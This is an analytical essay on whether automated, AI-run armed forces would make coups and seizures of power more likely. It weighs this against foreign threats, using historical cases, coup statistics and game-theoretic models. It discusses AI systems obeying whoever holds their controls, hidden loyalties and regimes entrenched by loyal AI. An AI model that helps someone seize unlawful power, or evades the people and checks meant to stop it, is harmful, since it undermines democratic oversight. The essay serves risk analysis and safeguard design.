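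France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria. Most were conscripts, and many of them had transistor radios. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in his general's uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. Radio carried the speech to Algeria. Conscripts in many units then refused to move, disabled vehicles or confined officers who supported the putsch. Air force pilots flew transport aircraft to France before the paratroopers could use them. Challe gave himself up on 26 April. The generals' poor planning also contributed to the putsch's failure.

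If robots had been doing the conscripts' work, the first night would have gone much the same, because Challe already had a willing regiment. De Gaulle's speech would have mattered much less, since only a few operators and mechanics could have acted on it. Pilotless transport aircraft would have stayed where the rebels could use them. The outcome would then have depended on who controlled the machines. No appeal from Paris could have turned them against Challe if his old headquarters controlled them. If Paris did, de Gaulle could have shut them down or sent them against the paratroopers, and the putsch might have collapsed within hours.

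### Seoul, December 2024

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10.30 pm. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police closed the Assembly's gates and special forces arrived by helicopter. Under the constitution a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so Yoon had to ensure that fewer than 151 of the 300 members could meet and vote to end it.

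His orders slowed as they went down the chain of command. Officers who controlled the capital's airspace delayed the helicopters because nobody had told them what the flight was for. Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the army's special warfare command, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out. Yoon denied giving such an order, and the soldiers never carried one out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on their way to the Assembly. Soldiers broke windows to enter the building, but they mostly avoided using force against the staff and citizens in their way.

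At about one in the morning, 190 members of South Korea's National Assembly voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it found that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

The vote came about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, so even short delays mattered. Robots that accepted his orders would not have asked what the flight was for or hung back at a bridge, and they could have blocked the chamber doors without firing a shot. He would still have had to deal with the crowd outside and with opponents in his own party, 18 of whom voted against him. He might also have had to give explicit instructions that left a record of his intentions.

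Law-following machines could have done better than the soldiers. South Korea's constitution gives martial law no power over the Assembly, so the machines should have refused to enter it at all. But they would have had to recognise the violation within minutes, while the president and his defence minister insisted that the order was legal.

These two cases show that soldiers can refuse to help seize power, but not that they usually do. Chile's armed forces obeyed the plotters in 1973, and Peru's helped Fujimori in 1992. If the minister assumed her infantry would certainly refuse, she would overestimate how much protection automation removes.

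### Counting coups and asking soldiers

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), of which 227 succeeded. Singh's list is longer although it covers fewer years, which shows how much the total depends on what a scholar counts as an attempt. In both lists, about half the attempts succeeded. If the world had 140 independent countries in an average year, Powell and Thyne's count implies that the average chance of a successful coup in a given country was about 2.7% a year.

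That average is far too high for a long-established democracy. Suppose the minister lists 25 such countries, follows them for 60 years and finds no successful military coup in those 1,500 country-years. When no events are observed, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of observations, or 0.2% a year. Her list understates the risk, though, because it leaves out democracies that looked stable until they fell. Chile and Uruguay were among Latin America's oldest democracies when their armed forces took power in 1973. Adding those two coups gives a rate of a little over 0.1% a year.

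Power grabs by presidents are harder to count, because many presidents remove the checks on their power over several years, so no single day marks the coup. John Chin, Joseph Wright and David Carter, who compile data on coups, found 148 attempted self-coups from 1946 to 2020, including 38 in democracies. With perhaps 60 democracies in an average year, that is a little under one attempt per 100 democracies each year, and the rate is presumably lower for older democracies. The minister should therefore expect a higher starting risk from an elected leader than from the army. Davidson takes the same view of established democracies, citing Venezuela and Hungary.

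Surveys give some idea of how much resistance a plotter would meet from soldiers. From 13 to 30 June 2025, UMass Amherst (2025) asked 818 active-duty members of the US armed forces when they would disobey a superior's order. According to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025), 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know and 2% had no comment. The researchers concluded that the other 80% understood their duty to disobey unlawful orders. Soldiers have good reason to know this duty, because those who carry out a clearly illegal order can face a court martial and cannot use a superior's order as a defence, according to Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025).

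Understanding the duty is easier than acting on it. Charli Carpenter, who directs the survey, says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* that what troops would do "when push comes to shove" is a murkier question. In a self-coup, the order would also come from someone familiar, with a legal excuse and during a frightening emergency. The 80% figure shows that an American plotter couldn't take obedience for granted, but it doesn't give the minister the probability that a unit would refuse.

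Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* describes a survey of lieutenant colonels and colonels, and their naval equivalents, at American war colleges. About 74% of them were from the Army. Just over 87% believed that senior strategic officers may in some circumstances disobey a civilian order that is lawful but immoral or unwise. Officers like these might well obstruct a president who ordered them to close the legislature. Some of them might also obstruct a lawful government whose policy they considered disastrous, as the generals in Algiers considered de Gaulle's.

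Davidson told AXRP that his guess for the overall chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by supposing that a couple of necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, which multiplies to 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a president or a company could do it. On The Cognitive Revolution he again said 10%, over 30 years, compared with about 2% from existing political trends if AI played no part. If the risk is spread evenly over the 30 years, these estimates imply that AI raises it from about 0.07% a year to about 0.35%. He would not give a figure for the next five years.

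His guess mainly gives a rough idea of the size of the risk. He works on this danger for a living, and his 10% includes companies, propaganda and surveillance as well as robot soldiers. The minister can affect only part of that risk by keeping her infantry. If automated ground forces accounted for a quarter of the extra eight percentage points, the part she can affect would be two points over 30 years.

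### Reasons to expect less danger

An automated force will still need people, including operators, mechanics, programmers and communications staff. The minister's plan keeps 3,000 of them, and in Algiers a few pilots and mechanics did much to weaken the putsch. But they can stop a coup only if they find out in time and have the means to act. A mechanic who refuses to repair a robot may cripple the force in a fortnight, but the attempt in Seoul was over in about six hours. The minister should therefore count only the people who could halt the machines within that time, and ask who appoints them.

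Armies and legislatures may also be too careful to allow such a force. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Congress has a large say in military purchasing and doesn't want a president or a general to seize power. Any army also has reason to avoid giving one AI system control of everything, since a foreign enemy might hack it. Davidson expects people to raise the alarm and take precautions, but he worries that they will fix one weakness and leave another, and that warnings about hidden loyalties will sound hypothetical when a rival is visibly arming.

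The lack of any precedent also counts against the theory. Arms manufacturers have had fighter aircraft and missiles for generations, and Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He suggests this is because soldiers have to operate the weapons, and because no single company supplies everything, so several would have to conspire. Automation removes the first obstacle and a dominant AI supplier would remove the second, so the good record may not last. But that argument rests on how a coup could happen, and the minister should give it less weight than she would give even a few actual cases.

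Sceptics can also argue that a president doesn't need robots to seize power. Hugo Chávez and his successor used human soldiers and officials to remove the checks on their office in Venezuela, and existing surveillance software could help a leader do something similar. Davidson doubts, however, that a US president could gain absolute power quickly this way, because amending the Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A president who could get no further might push through a careless automation of the military and use it to complete the takeover. Robots matter most at that last stage, when opponents have lost in the courts or at the polls and can only refuse to cooperate.

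Automation might make a coup less likely than it is now. Davidson argues that soldiers can come to support a coup, as many have, if they think the government is corrupt and failing, whereas engineers could in principle build AI that refuses to take part in a much wider range of circumstances. This benefit depends on whether anyone can specify what the AI should do when a court, a legislature and a president disagree about the law, and whether tests can show that it would do so.

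### A rough figure for the minister

The chance of a seizure of power is the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Automation can change the chance of success, and with it the chance of an attempt, because people are more likely to try something that looks easy. The figures below are invented, like those for the foreign risk, and cover ten years.

| Assumption | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Chance of a seizure of power |
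|---|---|---|---|
| Six brigades of soldiers | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Machines that obey whoever commands them | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| The same machines, and their obedience tempts more people to try | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Machines that reliably refuse unlawful orders | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

The 50% figure is the worldwide success rate for coups, most of which took place in countries with weaker institutions than hers. She may think it too low for a president with an obedient robot army, or too high for a colonel who controls one brigade of six. If the number of attempts stays the same, obedient machines add 0.8 percentage points to the risk over ten years. Her share of Davidson's estimate is similar, at about 0.7 points over the same period, but the agreement is weak support because both figures rely on guesses.

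Her estimate is most likely to be wrong about the chance that an attempt succeeds, because human supervision of the machines may exist only on paper. She can test this with an exercise in which one team plays the plotters, first with a general's access to the machines and then with the president's. An umpire records how many people the team had to persuade or deceive, and how long it took before anyone could have switched the units off. The team then tries the same plot with an ordinary brigade. If the plot needed 400 willing people with the soldiers and six with the robots, that result is better evidence about her own army than any worldwide average.

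She should repeat the exercise after every major software update or change of command. She should take it as a warning if a president insists on personal control of the machines, a chief of staff replaces experienced operators with political friends, or a staff officer can't name the people on duty who have the power to stop the machines.

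## Checking whether foreign threats make coups more or less likely

The minister now has a rough figure for each risk, but she worked them out separately. In the years when she most wants the robots, her figure for the danger at home will be too high if a threatening rival makes her generals more loyal, and too low if it makes them more dangerous.

The traditional view is that foreign threats make coups more likely. A worse threat calls for a stronger army, and an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to overthrow its government. A ruler can avoid this danger by keeping the army weak, but then the enemy may win. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

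*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a simple game-theoretic model and concludes that this reasoning overlooks the enemies a general inherits by overthrowing the government. For instance, the officers who deposed Mali's president in March 2012 then had to face the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting.

### The general's choice

The game has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler moves first, choosing a general from one of the country's social groups and deciding what resources to give him. The general then either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Finally, the external threat arrives, either a foreign army or a rebellion, and whoever is in charge has to fight it.

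Let s be the strength of the general's army, which is his competence multiplied by his resources, and let T be the size of the threat. The general defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T), so an army equal to the threat wins half the time. The ruler's guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1).

Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and being dead or in prison is worth 0. Under the present government he receives benefits worth b, which are larger if he comes from a privileged group. A coup lowers his payoff by c whether or not it succeeds. If he stays loyal, he keeps his benefits only if he defeats the threat, so his expected payoff is b × s/(s + T). If he rebels, he has to defeat both the government and the threat, so his expected payoff is s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c.

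He stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging the two gives a threshold, T*, and he is loyal whenever T is at least that large:

T* = (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

A more competent general or a better-equipped army raises the threshold T*, so it takes a more serious threat to keep him loyal. Larger benefits lower it, as does having more to lose by attempting a coup. If T* is zero or less, he stays loyal even with no enemy.

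A strong threat therefore deters the general by making the country less valuable to seize, since it may soon fall to an enemy, while the burden of staging a coup, c, stays the same. The threat also endangers a loyal general's privileges, but he doesn't have to bear c to keep them. The argument doesn't depend on the coup damaging the army, since a general who succeeds in the model keeps all of it.

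McMahon and Slantchev drew their graphs for b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler. If the ruler gives the general resources of 0.25, his army has a strength of 4 and the threshold is 3.3.

| Size of the threat | Chance the army defeats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
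| 12 | 25% | 0.06 | −0.10 | Loyalty |

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup. Against a threat of 4, her best choice, given the cost of the army, is an army of strength 4, and its general stays loyal. Against a threat of 1, she would like an army of strength 3, but its general would rebel, so she builds one of about 2.19, which lowers her chance of defeating the enemy from 75% to 69%. She could also secure the general's loyalty with privileges. Raising the general's benefits from 0.25 to 0.50 would lower the threshold for an army of strength 4 to zero.

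### When the army knows more than the ruler

A well-informed ruler never suffers a coup in this model. McMahon and Slantchev therefore argue that coups happen because armies specialise in judging threats and often know more about them than the government does.

Suppose the ruler believes the threat is 4 when it is really 1. She pays for an army of strength 4, and the general, who knows the truth, attempts a coup with an 80% chance of success. Even if it fails, she must face the enemy without him, so her overall chance of keeping power is only 4%. The opposite mistake does her less harm. If she believes the threat is 1 when it is really 4, the general remains loyal, but his army of strength 2.19 has a 35% chance of winning instead of 50%.

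A ruler who is unsure how large the threat is usually does better with the smaller army, because overestimating the threat is much worse for her than underestimating it. With these numbers, she should pay for the larger army only if she is about 96% sure that the threat is large. That figure depends on the invented settings, and a general in a stable democracy would be far less inclined to rebel. Still, the result means that an exaggerated estimate like the missile gap can both waste money and give a large army to a general whom the real threat is too small to deter from rebelling.

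The general has good reason to encourage the mistake. If the threat is 1 and he reports it honestly, he gets an army of strength 2.19 and can expect a payoff of 0.17. If he persuades the ruler that the threat is 4, he can expect 0.34 from a coup, or 0.20 if he stays loyal, because he has better odds against the enemy. Even a loyal general therefore gains from exaggerating, so the minister can't treat an inflated report as evidence of a plot. She may also underestimate the threat, because a government that knows its generals exaggerate will discount their accurate warnings too. A second estimate from outside the armed forces, which she already wants for judging the rival, would reduce the knowledge advantage that makes the general dangerous.

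### The record of wars and coups

Coups seem to be rarer when a country faces an active foreign confrontation. Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External threats and political survival*, studied countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that those in a militarised confrontation with another state were about 60% less likely to have a coup attempt the following year. The result held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between stable and unstable countries. Disputes without a military element had no comparable association with coup attempts.

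The timing of disputes could still be misleading, because leaders who fear their officers may either start or avoid disputes abroad. Arbatli and Arbatli therefore used disputes that a country's allies had joined, according to the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous' *Military Coup* (2023). An ally's dispute can draw a country into a confrontation for reasons unrelated to how its own officers feel. The method fails if the ally's dispute affects coups in some other way, for example because the ally starts sending the government money and advisers.

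In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that coup risk falls during prolonged wars between states, and saw no sign that war increases it. They used event history modelling, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time and with circumstances.

Each pair of researchers explains the pattern differently. According to McMahon and Slantchev, Talmadge and Piplani think that war gives officers fewer opportunities to plot and makes them less sure who would join them. Arbatli and Arbatli think that a crisis rallies the public and makes the ruler's promises of money to the army more believable. McMahon and Slantchev add that the ruler and the general both learn from war how serious the threat is, which makes them less likely to make the mistakes that cause coups in their model. By that explanation, the risk of a coup should be highest after a long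 peace, when every threat is hypothetical and the two can come to judge it differently.

The minister is in roughly that position, since her rival is arming year after year but nobody has fired a shot. Kim (2018), in *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, argues that scholars have confused acute threats, which come from wars and militarised clashes, with the chronic threat of living in a dangerous neighbourhood. The evidence on chronic threats is less comforting. Kim (2016) found that rule by the military as an institution is more likely to emerge in states whose territory is under external threat. Kim (2019), in *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes*, attributes this to such threats militarising a country and unifying its officers. The same paper finds the effect for rule by a group of officers but not for rule by a military strongman,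 and finds no effect from isolated disputes.

These findings concern military regimes rather than coup attempts, so they don't directly contradict the 60% figure, but they do make it risky to apply that figure to a long arms build-up. The coup statistics also cover attempts, while automation would mainly change whether an attempt succeeds. *The International Determinants of Military Coup Behavior* points out that scholars still know very little about when and how coups succeed.

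### Rulers who provoke threats

If a confrontation abroad protects a ruler from his own officers, he has a reason to start one. Powell (2014) tested this in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, using global data from 1962 to 2000. He expected autocrats to lose this incentive as their armed forces became better funded, and democracies to keep it because greater military capability gives them the means. His results strongly supported both expectations.

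*Protecting the State* (McMahon, 2015) extends the model by letting the ruler make the threat worse. In this version, rulers behave aggressively only when they are unsure how serious the threat already is. McMahon tested the predictions on pairs of countries with a history of disputes between 1950 and 2001, measuring how long it took for a dispute to recur, and found support for them.

The minister's estimate of the foreign risk therefore depends partly on how her own government behaves. A president worried about his generals might raise the yearly chance of war, and on her earlier figures an extra half a percentage point doubled the expected harm from falling behind. In weaker states, the risk of a coup and the risk of war can keep raising each other for decades. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (2020) describes countries with relatively weak armed forces as trapped in "a vicious cycle of coups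 and conflict".

### An army that stands aside

McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general loses everything if the external threat wins. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) drops that assumption. An army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by letting a popular uprising or a rebellion succeed. A competent army often survives the change of regime intact, so its officers may have little reason to fight for the old ruler. In February 2011, Egypt's generals let protesters bring down President Hosni Mubarak, and the army kept its privileges.

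In the worked example, a general who stays loyal against a threat of 4 can expect a payoff of only 0.125. If he thinks the newcomers would let him keep benefits worth 0.15, he does better to stand aside. A larger threat makes standing aside more attractive because it reduces what he can expect from fighting. Paine concludes that only a radical movement, one that endangers everyone in the ruling elite, makes a competent army loyal.

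Paine writes about dictators and mass movements. A foreign conqueror who would disband the army and imprison its officers is more like the radical movement he describes than like a crowd demanding elections, so McMahon and Slantchev's result may still hold for invasions. Their theory applies less well to threats short of conquest. If the foreign rival wants a friendly government in the minister's capital and promises to leave the generals in their posts, the threat may not keep them loyal.

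A democracy may also need its soldiers to stand aside. The soldiers who held back in Seoul were disloyal from President Yoon's point of view, but in a democracy the minister wants officers who would fight an invader but refuse to fight the legislature. The word "loyalty" in these models therefore has to be interpreted carefully.

### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Rulers who distrust their officers often turn to coup-proofing, or arranging the armed forces so that a coup is hard to stage. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, examines how this affects promotion, training, command and information sharing. An army preparing for conventional war promotes capable officers, trains realistically in large units, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages them to talk to one another. Each of these practices would also help plotters, so a ruler who fears a coup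 tends to do the opposite.

South Vietnam's presidents guarded against coups even while the country was fighting for its survival. The first, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived a coup attempt in 1960 and an air attack on his palace in 1962 before officers overthrew him in November 1963. Diem gave orders from the palace directly to corps and division commanders, bypassing the General Staff. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. They also moved commanders frequently to stop them from building a following. Thieu's government banned even informal communication among officers.

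Training suffered. In the first half of 1969, 66% of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions did no training and only 4% did a month or more, although their American advisers treated training as a priority. The army's 1st Division was an exception. It was stationed near the border with North Vietnam, close to the enemy and too far from Saigon to stage a coup, and it adopted practices much like those of the North Vietnamese army.

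Talmadge's article explains why armies adopt these practices but doesn't measure how many battles they lose as a result. South Vietnam fell in 1975 for many reasons, including the withdrawal of American forces. In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Vipin Narang and Talmadge used a dataset that includes subtler signs of trouble between governments and armies as well as coups. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, they tested whether governments preoccupied with coups are less likely to win wars against other states, and concluded that such non-material factors help explain who wins. Coup-proofing is also linked to civil war. In *Leader Survival Strategies* (2017), Powell found that among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavily coup-proofed ones were considerably more likely to have a civil war when coup risk was high, but not when it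 was low.

McMahon and Slantchev dispute Talmadge's view that fearful rulers weed out able officers. In their model, a ruler does better to appoint the ablest general and limit his resources, because resources cost money and competence doesn't. As evidence, they traced 27 members of Saddam Hussein's high command from the last two years of the Iran–Iraq War. By 1990 or 1991, 11 still held the same post, 8 had been promoted, and the fate of 4 was unknown. This is a small sample from one dictatorship, and Hussein still had use for good generals, since he invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

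The minister's country has strong institutions and no history of coups, and Talmadge expects a government in that position to leave its army free to prepare for war. But robot brigades could give her a reason to start coup-proofing. She might require a code from the capital before any unit moves, or block direct links between units so that nobody can take over several at once. An enemy could then leave the machines idle at the front by jamming communications, and she would lose part of the military advantage she bought them for.

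### What automation would change

Nobody has tested any of these models on an automated army. What follows is analysis of their assumptions and not a research finding.

The first assumption concerns how much a coup damages the army. A coup usually weakens a human army, because officers are in prison, units distrust each other and the best regiments are guarding the palace. If we add to the model that even a successful coup halves the army's strength before it meets the enemy, the threshold in the worked example falls from 3.3 to about 1.3, so a much smaller threat is enough to keep the general loyal. A robot force that can be taken over by entering new credentials would keep its full strength, and that extra deterrent would disappear.

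Automation could also reduce c, the general's own cost, if he no longer has to recruit hundreds of people who might betray him. Cutting c from 0.30 to 0.10 raises the threshold from 3.3 to 18. A rival who frightened the general into loyalty when his army was human would no longer do so. Engineers could raise c by keeping permanent records of every order and putting a shutdown switch outside the general's control.

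The model leaves out soldiers' own interests and assumes that troops will follow their general, so it describes a robot army better than a human one. In a human army, the foreign threat can influence the ranks as well as the commander, since soldiers with families near the border may refuse to leave it to march on the capital. Machines have no families to protect, so this restraint would disappear. Talmadge and Piplani's explanation also weakens, because a plotter with obedient machines has less uncertainty about who will join him, and a factory can supply units near the capital while others are at the front. If engineers did build machines that reliably refused unlawful orders, they would refuse them regardless of the size of the foreign threat.

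The model also assumes that the ruler is the target of the coup. Suppose instead that the president is seizing power himself. He starts closing the legislature, and the general has to decide whether to stop him. The general can go along and keep benefits worth b. Or he can give up c to resist, with the same chance of success as before, to restore a constitution that he values at 1. These payoffs are the same as in the original game, so the threshold is the same too. In the worked example, the threat of 4 therefore deters the general from stopping the president's power grab, just as it deters him from overthrowing a lawful president.

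A foreign threat also gives such a president a pretext. In November 2025, South Korean prosecutors alleged that Yoon Suk Yeol had sent drones over Pyongyang in 2024 to provoke North Korea and justify martial law. Yoon denied this. A president with obedient machines would need a pretext mainly to persuade the public.

The minister can therefore lower her estimate only slightly to account for the foreign threat. She put the chance of an attempted seizure of power at 2% over ten years. Suppose that officers account for half of that risk, that her country spends half the decade in militarised disputes, and that those disputes cut officers' attempts by 60%. The chance of an attempt then falls from 2% to 1.7%. If obedient machines give each attempt a 50% chance of success, the chance of a successful seizure falls from 1.0% to 0.85%. The added risk of a president exploiting the same disputes could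 easily offset that reduction.

The first signs that a foreign threat is making a coup more likely would appear in how people talk about the threat. An analyst should look harder if the general staff's estimates rise just before each budget and exceed what observers later see, or if the president keeps emergency powers after a confrontation ends. Another bad sign is robot units staying near the capital while the supposed danger is at the border.

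McMahon and Slantchev warn that a government may be in grave danger when a threat suddenly ends, because the army it built is still there but has lost its reason to be loyal. In the worked example, a general who is loyal when the threat is 4 plots a coup if it falls to 1. After a war, most soldiers want to go home, and the government can shrink its army by letting them. But robots can stay in their depots fully armed, so before buying them, the minister should decide who would have to disable them, and how soon, if the rival backed down.

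## Comparing the two risks in one calculation

The minister can't just subtract one estimate from the other, because foreign defeat may be much worse than dictatorship, or much less bad. She also has to judge how much harm each would do.

### The decision rule

Let A be the harm a foreign defeat would do and H the harm of a seizure of power at home, measured in the same unit. Suppose that over ten years, automating faster lowers the chance of defeat by f and raises the chance of a seizure by d. Speed then prevents an expected harm of f × A and adds an expected harm of d × H, so the minister should automate faster only if

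f × A > d × H

Dividing both sides by f × H gives

A/H > d/f

The right-hand side, d/f, is the break-even ratio. It is how bad a defeat must be, relative to a seizure of power, for faster automation to be worth its risk. She can calculate it from the probabilities alone and then judge whether defeat is worse than that, without measuring either disaster in money or lives.

In an illustrative case, the slow timetable carries a 3% chance of defeat and a 0.5% chance of a seizure over ten years. The fast timetable changes these to 2% and 1%. It therefore lowers the chance of defeat by 1 percentage point (f) and raises the chance of a seizure by 0.5 points (d), which gives a break-even ratio of 0.5. The minister should choose the fast timetable if she thinks defeat would be more than half as bad as a seizure.

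Now suppose safeguards halve the added domestic risk, to 0.25 points, but reduce the military gain by a tenth, to 0.9 points. The ratio falls to 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. Whether to add the safeguards to a fast plan depends on a separate comparison. They lower domestic risk by 0.25 points but also lower protection against the rival by 0.1 points, so they are worth adding unless defeat is more than 2.5 times as bad as a seizure of power.

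The last column below gives the expected harm if the minister considers the two disasters equally bad and scores each at 100.

| Plan | Chance of defeat | Chance of a seizure | Break-even ratio | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.0% | 0.5% | – | 3.5 |
| Fast | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Fast, with safeguards | 2.1% | 0.75% | 0.28 | 2.85 |
| Fast, if the added domestic risk is ten times larger | 2.0% | 5.5% | 5 | 7.5 |
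| The same, with safeguards | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.8 | 5.1 |

If the rise in domestic risk is ten times larger, the minister who preferred speed does better to go slowly, even with safeguards, unless she thinks defeat would be nearly three times as bad as a seizure of power. That rise, five percentage points in a decade, is high but not absurd. Tom Davidson's guess for the United States, which covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, works out at a little under three points.

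She doesn't need the ratio when speed moves both risks in the same direction. Machines that reliably refuse unlawful orders may lower the domestic risk, in which case moving faster reduces both risks. But if haste produces machines that fail in battle, it increases both.

### How bad each outcome would be

Defeat can mean losing an island or living under occupation for decades. Germany occupied Paris for four years, while the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in 1940 and they did not regain their independence until 1991. Seizures of power also vary in how long they last. Fujimori governed Peru for eight years after closing Congress, and Chile's junta held power for more than sixteen.

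A and H are therefore averages. Suppose the minister scores a permanent tyranny at 100 and a disaster from which her country recovers within a few years at 20. If one defeat in ten leads to permanent conquest, the average defeat scores 28. If half of all seizures are permanent, the average seizure scores 60. Defeat is then 0.47 times as bad as a seizure, which is high enough to justify the fast plan with safeguards but not without them.

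The assumption that a country recovers from half of all seizures has some historical support. V-Dem, a research institute that tracks democracy worldwide, finds that over the last 30 years democracy returned in 54% of the cases in which it had broken down. These recoveries came, on average, within about five years of the start of the decline. But the rulers in those cases depended on human soldiers and officials, and some of the restored democracies soon declined again.

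Automation could make recovery much rarer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could store and copy its AI systems unchanged, much as religions have preserved their scriptures for centuries, so the systems could stay loyal indefinitely. Forethought adds that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with AI.

If people could reverse only one seizure in ten once the army was automated, the average seizure would score 92 instead of 60. The simple rule leaves out this increase because it lets automation change the chance of a seizure but not the harm. On the slow timetable, the expected domestic harm is 0.5% of 60, or 0.30. On the fast one, it is 1% of 92, or 0.92. The fast timetable therefore fails, because it adds 0.62 of domestic harm to prevent 0.28 of foreign harm. The plan with safeguards also fails, adding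 0.39 of domestic harm to prevent 0.25 of foreign harm.

A foreign conqueror with an automated army might be just as hard to remove as a domestic ruler with one. If half of all defeats became permanent, the average defeat would also score 60. The plan with safeguards would then prevent 0.54 of foreign harm and add 0.39 at home, so it would again be worth adopting, while the plan without them would narrowly fall short. Much of the minister's answer therefore depends on whether machines would entrench a domestic ruler more than a foreign one, and no historical record can settle that.

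A coup in the country that leads in AI could also affect other countries. Forethought argues that very rapid progress might make one country dominant over all others, so whoever seized power there could control the rest of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a small lead might grow into dominance. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if growth accelerates, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), an economy one unit of time ahead is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival is at t = 2.

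The minister governs a mid-sized democracy, so a coup there would be very unlikely to spread worldwide. Officials in Washington have to allow for the possibility that a US coup would, so they should give H a much larger value. They could reasonably demand stronger safeguards than she does, even if they used the same probabilities.

### Would a foreign victor be worse?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest of the threats he considers, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks a victory for the party could end in a global totalitarian dictatorship. He ranks democracies that compete in AI second.

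His critics doubt that it would matter so much who won. One commenter on the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* objected that an American victory would give power to whoever was governing at the time, who might then use AI to keep it. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that a ruling party needs to rule harshly only while it fears losing power, so it might relax once AI made it secure. That is possible, but a government that no longer fears its citizens also has less reason to look after them.

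Another essay on that forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, finds it strange that Amodei wants to help arm the United States when he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their own government's AI. Under the decision rule, repression inside China belongs in A only to the extent that it would result from defeat by a rival, because faster American automation doesn't prevent repression that would happen anyway.

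The minister should ask more practical questions, namely what her particular rival did in territory it took before, whether it wants to govern her country or only extract concessions, and whether allies could later force it out. She should ask the same questions about the president and the generals. Having to live among the people they ruled might restrain them, though it didn't save the victims of Chile's junta.

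### Speed, safeguards, or both

Hegseth put speed first in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no figures for either. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. He therefore wants the forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

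Hegseth's comparison considers the risk of imperfect alignment, which means that AI does not do what people intend. It omits the risk that AI will obey someone plotting a power grab. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that a president who wanted a loyal robot army would need the same technology that makes AI do what a person wants. Accepting Hegseth's comparison therefore does not give an official an estimate of d.

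Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* criticises the memo for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two later directives, from June, in which the administration signals somewhat more caution while still claiming to seek faster adoption.

A better argument for speed comes from the dominance doctrine, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it. Its supporters, who include Aschenbrenner, expect a lead in AI to compound until the leader has weapons that can easily disable every opponent. If they are right, f could be enormous, because a small delay might decide the outcome. Other experts, whom the paper groups under the replacement doctrine, expect AI to do much of people's work without allowing any one country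 to prevail over all the others.

Anyone who accepts the dominance doctrine has to apply it to both sides of the rule. If the leading country can dominate the world, so can a person who seizes power in that country, and H becomes enormous as well. Amadori and colleagues note that a state might win the race and still be unable to remain stable internally. If the replacement doctrine is right, a coup in the leading country would do less harm abroad, but the case for haste is also weaker. An official who uses the first doctrine to calculate the benefits of speed and the second for its dangers will always favour speed.

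Forethought gives priority to domestic safeguards, which it wants in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. It believes early work on them could reduce the risk to very low levels. It also argues that while leaders don't know which of them will get the chance to seize power, they all have reason to support safeguards. This argument weakens once one leader is clearly ahead. A president who hopes to stay in office illegally may count a seizure of power as a benefit, so he is the wrong person to choose the value of H.

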